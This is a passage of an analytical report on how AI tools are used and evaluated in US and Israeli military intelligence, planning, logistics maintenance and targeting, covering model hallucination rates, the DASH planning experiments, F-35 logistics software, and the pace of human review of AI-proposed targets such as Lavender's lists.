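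Any measurement would also need repeating when the model changes. Anthropic's Claude powered the language tools until a contract dispute in 2026, when the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Fortune (2026) reported that in May the Pentagon announced agreements with OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and others to use their AI tools in operations. According to CSIS, it was still unclear in June which of their models would run in the Maven Smart System. A new model may handle the same documents differently, so analysts who have learned where Claude tends to go wrong will have to learn this again for its replacement.

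### How often leading models guess

Without error rates from Maven, the closest public evidence comes from tests of commercial models. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks models factual questions in a test called AA-Omniscience. The firm's "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses, rather than declining to answer, when it cannot answer correctly.

The rate varies widely between leading models. Some guess on most of the questions they cannot answer, while others usually decline.

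Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gives wrong answers to 12 and declines to answer the other eight. Its hallucination rate is 60%, because it gave wrong answers to 12 of the 20 questions it didn't get right, but only 13% of its answers are wrong. A model that answers 50 correctly, gets five wrong and declines the other 45 has a hallucination rate of 10%, and 9% of its answers are wrong. The two models are much closer in their share of wrong answers than in their hallucination rates, and the first answers 30 more questions correctly.

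The test is relevant to intelligence work because archives often do not contain the answer. A model that tends to guess may give one anyway, when it would be more useful to tell the analyst that the files do not contain it. The large differences between models suggest that the technology does not make guessing unavoidable, and that a buyer could choose a model that guesses less often.

But the test measures recall of facts, whereas a model in an intelligence system works largely from documents it is given. Telling a model to rely on those documents usually makes it invent less, so the rate in classified work could well be lower. It could also be higher, because secret reports are full of jargon and code names that rarely occur in public training data. A model can also give a wrong answer without guessing, for example by accurately repeating the 2023 report about the warehouse.

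### Intelligence that no analyst has touched

Errors like these matter more if no analyst reads the draft before it goes out. In June 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said the agency was already circulating products made entirely by machine. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that NGA puts a border around them with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The border also shows whether a machine analysed the image or only distributed the product. Whitworth wanted commanders, the defense secretary and the president to know this so that they could ask further questions.

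In September 2025, Whitworth said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence with the help of language models.

NGA does not appear to have said publicly whether it met that date. Whitworth left in November 2025. His successor, Bredenkamp, testified the following April about software that detects objects for analysts, but did not mention wholly machine-generated products. On 6 May 2026, weeks before the deadline, she said the agency was still finalising its AI framework and that humans would stay in the loop "on decisions that matter the most", according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). That wording would allow automatic products on lesser matters. NGA was sending out some fully automatic intelligence a year before the deadline, but it is not publicly known whether commanders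 now receive assessments written by a language model.

How worrying this would be depends on the product. An automatic count of ships in a harbour has the weaknesses of any object detector, but a commander can ask for the image to check it. An automatic explanation of why the ships have gathered there could fail at every step described above. Whitworth himself said that a human may need to double-check the model in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation.

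A warning label helps, but readers also need to know how often such products are wrong, and Whitworth did not mention any error rate on the label. He told The Cipher Brief that the best way to judge the agency's year was by how quickly it ran inference, the step in which a trained model processes new data, though he also stressed that it takes humans to train the machine to be right. The Pentagon inspector general's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* is secret, and so is its one recommendation, which is still listed as open.

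### Machine plans against human plans

The Air Force has published more about planning. In 2025 it ran three experiments in Las Vegas under the name DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software teams had about two weeks to build tools that propose courses of action, meaning outline plans for a military task, and the Air Force compared the results with those of human staff. After the first experiment it announced a sevenfold gain in speed with no more mistakes than humans made. It gave more detail on the other two:

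| Experiment | Task | Software | Human staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Match aircraft and weapons to given targets | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | 3 plans in about 16 minutes |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Varied problems, such as planning an airstrike or protecting a drifting ship | Under a minute; 97% of the best tool's plans workable | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans workable |

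In DASH 2 the software produced plans about 400 times as fast as the staff, according to a calculation in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But Major General Robert Claude, who helped run the experiments, said that not all the plans were viable. In *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he told The War Zone that the software might, for example, propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud, which can blind the sensor. An expert would catch this, but a hurried planner could miss it because the rest of the plan looks sensible.

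The official account is more favourable. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley wrote that the software's accuracy was "on par" with human performance, and that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. This need not contradict Claude, since the human plans may have had just as many flaws.

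A tool that is as accurate as a human can still give staff more work, because it produces far more plans to check. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, staff would have to find and reject about 90 bad plans per problem. Checking even ten plans at two minutes each would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write three of their own. The overall speed-up is therefore much smaller than the factor of 400, unless planners check only a few plans or none.

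By DASH 3, the software appeared to be clearly better than the staff, and Colonel John Ohlund, who led the effort, said his team saw no hallucinations. However, the 97% was the score of the best of seven teams' tools, and the Air Force did not publish the others' scores. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that made a good starting point.

Ohlund himself listed further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the staff's normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents. The humans forgot parts of them under pressure, but the best software retained them. The company behind the 97%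 figure had cleaned all the data and adjusted every spreadsheet beforehand.

Some of these conditions are fair to both sides. War also confronts staff with unfamiliar problems and little time, and software that keeps every detail of a briefing has a real advantage in those circumstances. But clean data is not a fair condition, because reports in a real headquarters arrive late, contradict each other and use different formats, and there may be no time for a company to tidy them up.

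DASH 3 also did not show whether the tools had overcome the weakness that Claude described. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers introduced it by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. A tool could therefore score well without working out how cloud affects an infrared sensor.

The experiments are good evidence that software can produce usable first drafts of plans far faster than people can, but weak evidence of how those plans would fare in a war. Ohlund said that none of the tools from DASH 3 was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. Models have improved a good deal since 2025, so newer tools may well do better, but checking the plans will still take time.

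### Why errors in analysis are hard to score

When a detector labels a rock as a truck, a second analyst can look at the image and correct the label. But if an analyst or a model predicts a 70% chance that a militia will attack within a month, no one can check the forecast until the month is over. Even then, one outcome is little evidence of the forecast's accuracy, because a 70% chance is compatible with both an attack and a quiet month.

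Forecasters deal with this by scoring many predictions together. The Brier score of a single forecast is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast of an attack scores 0.09 if the attack comes and 0.49 if it does not. A lower average over many forecasts is better. This works only if the assessments contain clear probabilities and deadlines. "The militia may be preparing for operations" has neither, so it can never be proved wrong, and language models produce such sentences as readily as people do.

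Analysts often never find out whether an assessment was correct, because the adversary keeps its intentions secret or a strike destroys the building along with the evidence of what was inside. A warning can also change the outcome. If troops reinforce a base because of an assessment and a militia calls off its attack, a correct warning looks like a false alarm.

Plans are hard to evaluate for a related reason, because a commander carries out at most one and nobody learns how the others would have gone. The assessors in the DASH experiments therefore judged on paper whether plans were "workable". Henley and Breaking Defense do not report how the assessors decided this, or whether they knew which plans came from a machine. If the assessors overlooked the same factor as the software, they would have called a bad plan workable.

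Armed forces could still test parts of the process. They could measure the search's recall by hiding known documents in an archive and counting how many it finds. Reviewers could check a sample of drafts to see whether each reference supports its claim and whether the draft keeps every "may" from its sources. These tests would catch many of the errors in the warehouse example, but they wouldn't detect a false source report.

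The lack of scores matters more because conclusions from one analysis become sources for later ones. NGA feeds its analysts' observations back into its AI systems to improve later analysis, which an agency official named Baker called a "virtuous data cycle", according to MeriTalk. This works well when the analyst has corrected the AI's output. But if a tired analyst accepts the claim that the warehouse holds rockets, it is archived under a human's name, and the next search may retrieve it as independent confirmation.

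## What has AI achieved, and where has it failed, in military logistics?

Logistics should be the easiest part of military AI to assess, because its forecasts can soon be checked against what happens. If a model predicts that a gearbox will fail and mechanics leave it in place, they will find out whether the model was right. US forces report that such forecasts have saved hundreds of millions of dollars, and believe the forecasts have prevented several crashes. Yet most of the services have no agreed way to measure the benefit. The best-documented failure, in the software that supports the F-35 fighter, came largely from missing records and had little to do with AI.

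### An early success in the Gulf War

In 1990 and 1991, US planners moving an army to the Persian Gulf had to decide when troops and supplies would travel and on which ships and aircraft. One late ship could disrupt much of the schedule. A program called DART (Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool) helped them revise the schedule and check whether the available transport was enough for it.

DART used knowledge-based systems, an older branch of AI in which people write the rules that the software applies, and not machine learning. The planners had only an early version, since a 1992 report for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, described the finished tool almost two years after the war (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description*).

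A US Department of Commerce report stated that DART's use in the war had paid back all US government investment in AI research over 30 years. This is hard to verify because it depends on what the same deployment would have cost without DART. But planners could at least see whether a proposed schedule overfilled a ship and, later, whether the cargo had arrived on time.

### From a sensor reading to a new part

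Much of today's logistics AI is for predictive maintenance. The older approaches are to repair a part after it breaks or to replace it on a fixed schedule. For example, mechanics might change a vehicle's tyres every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever their condition, according to *Military Readiness* (2022) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. With predictive maintenance, mechanics try to change a tyre late enough to avoid waste but before it bursts at speed and damages the suspension.

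On a helicopter, sensors record the gearbox's vibration and temperature in flight, and mechanics record every inspection and repair. After landing, someone transfers the sensor data to a computer. Developers use many such histories to build a failure model, which estimates from the latest readings how likely the gearbox is to fail within, say, the next 50 flying hours. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the software sends an alert. A mechanic then inspects the gearbox, replaces it or leaves it alone, and records what they did and found. Developers add that entry to the data they use to train the next version of the model.

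The model that predicts equipment failures may use machine learning, but GAO points out that predictive maintenance does not always require AI. An alert that goes off above a fixed temperature, for example, is ordinary automation.

### When an alert is worth acting on

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 parts of one kind, and 20 of them will fail in the coming months. A model flags 75 parts, including 15 of those 20. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 15 out of 75, or 20%. Its recall, the share of failing parts it finds, is 15 out of 20, or 75%.

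The model can still save money with four false alerts for every correct one. Suppose a planned replacement costs $2,000, and a failure in use costs either $20,000 or $8,000, including the new part, the delay and any damage to other parts. Suppose an inspection costs $200 and always shows whether a part is bad.

| What mechanics do | Total cost if a failure costs $20,000 | Total cost if a failure costs $8,000 |
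|---|---|---|
| Wait for all 20 failures | $400,000 | $160,000 |
| Replace all 75 flagged parts | $250,000 | $190,000 |
| Inspect the 75 and replace the 15 bad ones | $145,000 | $85,000 |

Replacing every flagged part saves money if the precision multiplied by the cost of a failure exceeds the cost of a replacement. At 20% precision, a failure must cost more than five times as much as a replacement. Higher recall increases the saving but does not change this threshold. Inspecting flagged parts before replacing them makes the model worthwhile in both columns, though real inspections are less reliable than the one assumed here. According to GAO, one airline claims that more than 95% of its maintenance alerts are valid. At that precision, nearly any failure that costs more than a planned replacement is worth preventing.

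Safety and the supply of spares can matter more than money. A gearbox that fails in flight can kill the crew, which justifies many false alerts. But replacing all the flagged parts takes 75 spares at short notice, whereas waiting for failures takes 20 over several months. If the store has only 30, the forecast is of limited use without inspections to show which aircraft need the spares.

### Twenty years of pilot projects

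The Pentagon first told the services to pursue predictive maintenance in 2002 and issued fuller instructions in 2007. By June 2022, the services had not fully introduced it on any of the crewed weapon systems that GAO reviewed. Aircraft were furthest ahead. The Army began fitting sensors to its Apache helicopters in 2005 and later equipped every Apache and Black Hawk. Yet it did not regularly use forecasts to replace parts or postpone scheduled maintenance on any of its aircraft, and some officials still considered the method somewhat experimental.

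The services did report some successes to the auditors:

| Service | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Army | Four serious aircraft accidents avoided; $215 million saved on Black Hawks over six years |
| Navy | An estimated 29 emergency helicopter landings avoided, together with the Marine Corps; about 80% fewer episodes in which jet pilots were impaired, for example by lack of oxygen |
| Marine Corps | 32% less downtime and 69% fewer maintenance hours for amphibious assault vehicles after 18 months |
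| Air Force | $5 million saved on ten B-1 bombers in two years |

The safety cases are the most convincing because some left physical evidence. Mechanics found contaminated or cracked bearings on Navy and Marine Corps helicopters. Sensors on an Apache detected a fault in the nose gearbox, which might have failed within hours. An Army commander thought the warning may have saved two lives and the helicopter.

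The financial figures are weaker evidence because the services calculated them themselves and had to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Army officials told GAO that they did not have the data to show that predictive maintenance had caused any improvement in readiness. It is also unclear how much the Navy's forecasting tool reduced episodes among jet pilots. Episodes rose from 13 in fiscal year 2010 to 165 in 2017, and the Navy introduced the tool in 2019, so other measures may have contributed to the fall. The results also do not separate the effects of machine learning from those of simpler methods. Even the Army's largest reported saving, if correct, comes to about $36 million a year, while the Pentagon spends nearly $90 billion a year maintaining its weapon systems.

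Much of the services' difficulty came from shortages of equipment, bandwidth and staff rather than from the quality of the forecasts. The Army had too few portable computers for collecting data from its vehicles. The Navy had increased sensor readings from once an hour to once a second, but its ships had limited bandwidth for sending the data ashore. The number of uniformed maintenance staff fell by about 29,000 between 2007 and 2021, and mechanics at one site said that documenting predictive work separately took time away from more urgent repairs. If mechanics skip this paperwork, there is less data for training the next model.

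By January 2026 the services had carried out nine of the report's 16 recommendations, according to GAO's follow-up. All four had put someone in charge, and all except the Marine Corps had a plan. But only the Navy had set metrics and a way to monitor results. The Army said it might have metrics in 2027.

### The Air Force's and Army's tools

The US Air Force's main forecasting tool, the Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant (PANDA), uses machine learning. According to the Air Force's *PANDA* page, it analyses past failures of a component to predict when others like it will fail, and it checks an aircraft's sensor data for signs that a component is wearing out. Hardin reports in *Rapid Sustainment Office's Condition Based Maintenance Plus artificial intelligence toolkit* that PANDA is now the official Air Force system for predictive maintenance.

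The Air Force has raised the ceiling of its PANDA contract with C3 AI from $100 million to $450 million, according to GovConWire's *Air Force Awards $450M Contract Modification to C3 AI*. There is little public evidence of what it gets for the money. In May 2025 C3 AI said that the system could increase aircraft availability "by up to 25%", but this is the seller's forecast. The Air Force says the wider programme saves thousands of maintenance hours a year. One full-time mechanic works roughly 2,000 hours a year, so the saving could equal the work of just a few people. Neither figure shows how many of the system's alerts were correct.

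The Army is testing a different kind of tool, AI-Assisted Maintenance, which finds repair instructions when soldiers type a question on a phone or laptop. Soldiers have traditionally searched bulky paper manuals for instructions on fixing a vehicle or radio. Colonel Cory Armstead said early versions of the tool produced "a lot of hallucinations" (Lawrence, 2026, *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs*). After several attempts, the developers had the software pull its answers directly from digitised manuals.

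Language models work with intelligence archives in a similar way, but manuals suit the method better because a manual usually contains an authoritative answer, and a soldier can check the tool's answer against the page and the equipment. About 4,000 users have given feedback, mostly requests for more types of equipment or changes to the procedures. This shows interest in the tool, but not how often its answers are wrong.

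So far the Army has digitised 200 to 250 manuals out of thousands. The tool's fault forms and its display of spare-part stocks are ordinary automation. The tool cannot yet forecast repairs, a capability Armstead called "the vision".

### Aircraft grounded by missing records

The Autonomic Logistics Information System, or ALIS, supports mission planning, maintenance and the supply of parts for the F-35. It holds an electronic record for certain parts, including how much longer each part may stay in use. If a record is missing or wrong, ALIS signals that the aircraft should not fly. This check follows a fixed rule and involves no machine learning.

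The rule is sensible, since a part without a history might be near the end of its life. But often the part was fine and its record was just missing or wrong. Users at all five US bases visited for GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) said that ALIS often flagged aircraft that mechanics knew to be safe. Of 263 spare parts delivered to one base in June 2018, 213 had no electronic record. At another base, squadron leaders commonly let aircraft fly with more than 20 missing or incorrect records.

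One base reported that it lost 9% of its possible flying hours in a year while waiting for help with ALIS problems, mostly missing or wrong records. Two others put the loss from ALIS at 2% and 0.5%, but those figures are too low because they leave out cases in which a commander overrode the software. F-35s were unable to fly any mission about 40% of the time that year, so ALIS was probably not the main reason they were grounded. GAO had earlier attributed the problem mostly to a shortage of spare parts.

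Missing records also cost money. Nextgov's *Sustainment issues plague F-35's logistics IT backbone* (2020) reports that the Pentagon spent $303 million between 2015 and 2018 on labour to bring parts up to the contract's specifications. It also reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found the department had paid bonuses based on "inflated and unverified" figures for aircraft availability. The people who count logistics outcomes can have an interest in the result, even if those outcomes are easy to observe.

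The government's original order was partly to blame. GAO's Diana Maurer told Federal News Network that the government had asked the contractor, Lockheed Martin, for a logistics system without setting specific requirements for accuracy. More than five years after GAO first recommended performance measures for ALIS, the Pentagon still had none, and its testers mainly checked whether each new version was better than the last.

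In 2020 the Pentagon planned to retire ALIS within two years and replace it with the Operational Data Integrated Network, or ODIN. The first 14 sets of ODIN hardware reached squadrons between July 2021 and January 2022, according to Defense Daily. The replacement was still under way in fiscal year 2025, according to *F-35 Lightning II* by DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing. New hardware alone would not supply missing records, and DOT&E urged the programme to verify fixes in ALIS before moving the ALIS software onto ODIN.

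Allied air forces that fly the F-35 also use ALIS, and as of 2020 all F-35 data passed through a central computer unit that Lockheed Martin owned. The detailed accounts of ALIS's faults come from American bases, so it is unclear whether allied crews fared better.

### Forecasting spare parts and supplier trouble

A forecast that a part will fail helps only if a replacement is available. The Air Force chose the KC-135 for an "All-in" trial of predictive maintenance, but when GAO visited an Air Force tanker unit, the unit had no extra spares to support the method. Shortages also limited the use of predictive maintenance on the B-1 bomber.

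Forecasts of how many spares a fleet will need can be badly wrong. The Air Force's newer KC-46A tanker had higher failure rates than expected, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO: Tanker Fleet Struggling with Readiness due to Parts Shortage, KC-46 Delays*. The tanker is based on the Boeing 767 airliner, but officials said the requirements for the military version "differ substantially". An estimate based on airline experience would therefore be subject to the same kind of distribution shift as an object detector used in a new landscape.

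The F-35 programme also underestimated its need for spares. Its aircraft could fly at least one type of mission 67% of the time in fiscal year 2021, but 44% of the time in 2025, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). The programme's review found that maintenance staff waited until parts ran out before ordering more, although they had data they could have used to predict the best time to order. The programme now wants about $13.7 billion in extra funding through 2031, roughly half of it for spare parts and repair materials, and plans to improve its spare-parts models.

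None of the six problems in that review was the logistics software, ALIS. But ALIS may still have contributed to some of them, because GAO had found in 2020 that the Pentagon recorded groundings caused by ALIS as supply or maintenance problems.

Supply-chain risk models use information about companies and deliveries to warn that a supplier may go bankrupt, fall behind or depend on a single source. Such warnings could be valuable for a part like the F-35's canopy, which industry cannot make fast enough. But there seems to be no public record of how often the military's models are right. This fits the admission by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, that the department was not good at integrating its supply chains.

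### Workarounds as an early sign of failure

F-35 crews did not always trust ALIS, so they tracked inspection deadlines and other critical data in spreadsheets. One base estimated that this took 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year, the equivalent of about three to five full-time jobs. An Air Force base had 20 people working full time on ALIS problems. Many squadrons went back to older software to track training.

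These workarounds were a warning that the Pentagon could have acted on much earlier. GAO had reported time-consuming workarounds in 2014, more than five years before it described the spreadsheets. Official availability figures showed much less of the problem, partly because the workarounds kept jets available. If a crew spends an evening correcting records so that a jet can fly the next morning, the jet still counts as available, with the crew's time recorded as maintenance.

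When an F-35's mission systems become unstable, the pilot may have to reset them in flight. ALIS, the jet's logistics system, cannot log these resets automatically, and pilots have often failed to report them, so the reliability figures understate the problem, according to the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E). The office has recommended automatic recording every year since its fiscal year 2022 report.

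People may work around software because it is bad, but also because it is unfamiliar or creates extra paperwork. In the Navy's first trial of predictive maintenance aboard a ship, the crew of the destroyer USS Mason did not act on the alerts. Officials told GAO that incorrect algorithms were among the reasons. For a second trial, the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, who then acted on more alerts. Because the Navy made both changes at once, it is unclear which mattered more. A better test would be to check whether the parts flagged in a sample of ignored alerts soon fail. If they do, the crew were wrong to ignore the alerts; otherwise, the model needs work.

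Workarounds can also be dangerous. F-35 users worried that crews who had learned to dismiss false alerts might dismiss a real one, and that someone could overlook a critical entry in a spreadsheet. One commander normally had his mechanics resolve data problems before a flight, but said that in wartime his squadron would fly with missing data and accept the risk.

### Parts that never get the chance to fail

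In predictive maintenance, once a mechanic has replaced a part, nobody can observe whether it would have failed. Better record-keeping cannot fully solve this problem.

Suppose mechanics replace all 75 flagged parts in the earlier example. The only parts that then fail in use are the five the model missed. If the mechanics log every replacement as a failure prevented, the model appears to have a precision of 100% and a recall of 75 out of 80, or 94%. If developers count only failures in use, all 75 alerts appear to have been false alarms. Neither count shows the true precision, which is still 20%.

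The same problem affects the next model trained on these records. If its developers treat every replaced part as a failure, it learns to repeat the old model's false alerts. If they treat replaced parts as healthy, it may learn that strong vibration is harmless, because the parts that vibrated most were replaced and so never failed in use. Statisticians have methods for handling data on parts that left service early, but these work properly only if the records include everything that led to the removal. Records often leave something out, such as a mechanic replacing a part because it sounded wrong.

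Dismantling removed parts can help show whether alerts were justified. A cracked bearing is good evidence that an alert was, although it does not show how many more hours the bearing would have lasted. Developers can also run a new model for several months without showing its alerts to mechanics. In the example, 15 of the 75 flagged parts would then fail, and developers could measure the model's true precision. Withholding alerts is acceptable for a lorry's alternator but not for a helicopter's gearbox, so the evidence is likely to be poorest for the most important parts.

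Targeting has a similar but wider gap, because a strike can destroy the evidence of whether the alert was right. Misses are also harder to detect. Users find out that the model missed a failing part when it eventually breaks, but a rocket launcher that the software missed may drive away without anyone learning it was there.

Logistics staff therefore have much better opportunities to count errors than targeting staff do. They also work under less secrecy, and admitting a false alert usually has few consequences for them. Even so, three of the four US services reviewed had not set up adequate measures by January 2026, more than 23 years after the first policy. Armed forces may well try harder when lives are at stake, and battle damage assessment gives targeting staff a routine for reviewing results. But experience in logistics suggests that armed forces will not measure errors reliably just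 because they can.

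## What happens when targets are produced faster than people can check them?

Mechanics can often leave excess alerts until the next day, but staff who check targets in a war may not be able to wait, because a launcher can move or fire first. If software proposes more targets, an army needs more staff to check them or has to spend less time on each. According to an official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, AI raised the number of targets US forces could strike in a day from fewer than 100 to as many as 5,000. An Israeli officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name from a list used in Gaza, although the army's own checks had found about one name in ten to be wrong. The Israeli army denies that it worked this way.

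### What the speed figures count

The best-known comparison comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which about 20 people from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. An official told Breaking Defense that the smaller team could even outperform the older one. Probasco interviewed people involved and watched one exercise but gave no test data with the comparison, so it is unclear whether the two cells handled the same number of targets, took the same time or were right equally often. The figure of 20 also leaves out the staff of at least 21 companies that helped develop the software.

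In the comparison, about a hundredth of the people did the same work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites it as showing a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but a staffing ratio doesn't measure speed or accuracy.

The Army also hopes that its units will make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, which Probasco defines as choosing and dismissing targets. A unit that looked at 1,000 vehicles in an hour and dismissed 990 would meet this goal with ten targets left to strike. "Probe" is therefore an accurate verb in the Army Times headline *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, since the goal includes targets that are dismissed.

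The daily figures describe capacity. According to AIChief, a website that summarised the claim from Manson's book, capacity rose from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, then to as many as 5,000 after the military added large language models. CSIS, citing the same book, attributes the claim of a final fivefold gain to an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Neither source explains how the gain was measured, and there seems to be no public record of US forces striking anywhere near 5,000 targets in a day.

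More than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a White House count of more than 13,000 over the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, or about a third of the first day's rate.

CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System. But Manson pointed out, in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that such totals need not be due to AI, although US Central Command says it uses a variety of AI tools. Israel's earlier wars support her caution. According to +972 Magazine's late-2023 investigation *‘A mass assassination factory’*, Israel attacked 3,400 targets in 22 days in 2008 and about 1,500 in eight days in 2012, or roughly 155 and 190 a day, years before the army had its AI target factory.

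AI has also sped up warnings to aircrews. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, said it had cut the time it takes to get intelligence to the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). This makes delivery at least 400 times as fast. The figure measures how quickly a message travels, and nobody has to decide whether to kill someone before it is sent. A late warning can lead to the loss of the aircraft, which is worse than turning away unnecessarily because of a false one, so faster warnings are worth a good many errors.

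### Old targets and new ones

A targeting cell might start the day with 10,000 detections, from which its software proposes 1,000 targets. Officers approve 600, and aircraft strike 400. A spokesman could report any of these four figures as the number of "targets". Only the number struck shows how much force the army used, while the checking workload depends on the number proposed.

How much checking a target has had also depends on when the army found it. A radar station that analysts identified years ago has a file with images and perhaps a lawyer's opinion, while a launcher that appeared this morning has none. Many of the targets on the first day in Iran were probably old. The White House total included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets, and at least the factories were fixed sites. But the count doesn't show how many targets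 came from existing files, so outsiders can't tell how many the software helped to find and how many it only helped to match with weapons.

Old targets are quicker to approve than new ones, but an analyst has to confirm that an old headquarters is still a headquarters, whereas the task with a new launcher is to identify it. Even a detailed file doesn't help confirm this if the last look at the building was years ago. The strike on the school in Minab followed this pattern.

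### Minutes per target

If 20 reviewers are on duty at all times, together they have 20 × 1,440 = 28,800 minutes a day. The number of people who checked targets for the war with Iran is not public, so 20 is only an illustration, taken from the Scarlet Dragon cell.

| Pace | Targets per day | Minutes per target |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 38 days in Iran | 342 | 84 |
| First day in Iran | 1,000 | 28.8 |
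| Claimed capacity with language models | 5,000 | 5.8 |
| The Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, kept up all day | 24,000 | 1.2 |

These figures are generous because they assume that nobody takes a break, targets arrive evenly and one person checks each target. If two people must agree, the time per target halves. If 2,500 of the 5,000 targets arrive within four hours, each of those gets less than two minutes.

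But some targets need less attention than others. If 800 of a day's 1,000 targets had current files, the reviewers could spend ten minutes on each of those and 104 minutes on each of the 200 new ones.

Software can also make a check shorter without making it worse, by gathering the data for the analyst. If analysts used to spend 97% of their time on this, as Drew Cukor recalled, a half-hour check included less than a minute of analysis. An analyst who gets 5.8 minutes with all the data already on the screen could therefore think about the target for longer than before. But the software has to gather the right data, because the analyst no longer has time to look for anything it left out.

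The time spent checking each target is also partly a choice. Spending half an hour on each of 5,000 targets a day would take about 104 reviewers at a time, or a little over 300 across three shifts. That is less than a sixth of the staff of the 2003 cell. An army that uses AI to do the same work with a hundredth of the people has chosen to save labour, and it could instead assign some of the people it no longer needs for that work to checking targets.

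### How Israel refilled its target bank

Israel had long kept what it calls a target bank, a list of precise locations linked to Hamas and the Lebanese group Hezbollah. The bank used to grow slowly, according to a Washington Post investigation from late 2024, reprinted by the NZ Herald. Analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources and keep it up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the target before it entered the bank.

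Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, speeds up the search for targets. It combines the results of hundreds of algorithms that go through intercepted calls, satellite images and social networks, and it gives analysts the coordinates of possible tunnels, rockets and other targets. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging when it buried rockets. A former officer said this cut a week's work to 30 minutes. This task suits such software about as well as any, because the clue is specific and an analyst can check the photograph.

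Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new machine produced 100 in a day during the 2021 war. He was comparing a slow year with a busy day, so the implied increase of more than 700 times is not a reliable measure of the gain. At 50 a year, the army would have needed a century to prepare the more than 5,000 targets that Israel attacked in Gaza in 2014.

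How long the targets lasted is a better sign of the change. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the air force had run out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021, at 100 to 200 attacks a day. In the first 35 days of the 2023 war, it attacked 15,000 targets, almost 430 a day. Targets ran low again after the October 7 attack, but Gospel quickly supplied hundreds more, and the bombing did not pause. The army announced on 2 November that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets.

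Some of the increase had other causes. The army bombed 2,687 targets in the first five days and classed 1,329 of them as "power targets", such as high-rise blocks and public buildings. A former intelligence official said Hamas has something in every building in Gaza, so anyone who wants to turn a high-rise into a target can. An army can lengthen its target list by finding more rockets or by accepting weaker reasons to bomb a building, and the total alone doesn't show which it did.

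### Ten per cent of 37,000

Unlike Gospel, which marks places, the Lavender program marks people. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, revealed the program through interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, has a copy of the article.

According to these officers, developers trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program then searched for similar traits among nearly everyone in Gaza, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones. It gave each person a score from 1 to 100. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. At its peak, the resulting list had about 37,000 names.

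About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without reviewing the underlying intelligence. An officer whom the article calls B. spent about 20 seconds on each name, just long enough to confirm that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women. This check could not detect the most common mistake, which B. said occurred when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or another man.

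With a 10% error rate, we would expect about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list to be there by mistake. This is not an estimate of deaths, because the army may never have attacked many of the people on the list. The number of mistakes depends heavily on the length of the list. In earlier wars, officers compiled lists of a few dozen senior militants by hand. A list of 50 with a 20% error rate, twice Lavender's, would have contained ten mistakes.

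Sampling error adds fairly little uncertainty. If the sample had 400 names, the true error rate was probably between 7% and 13%, or 2,600 to 4,800 people. There are three stronger reasons to doubt the 10% figure, and all suggest that it is too low.

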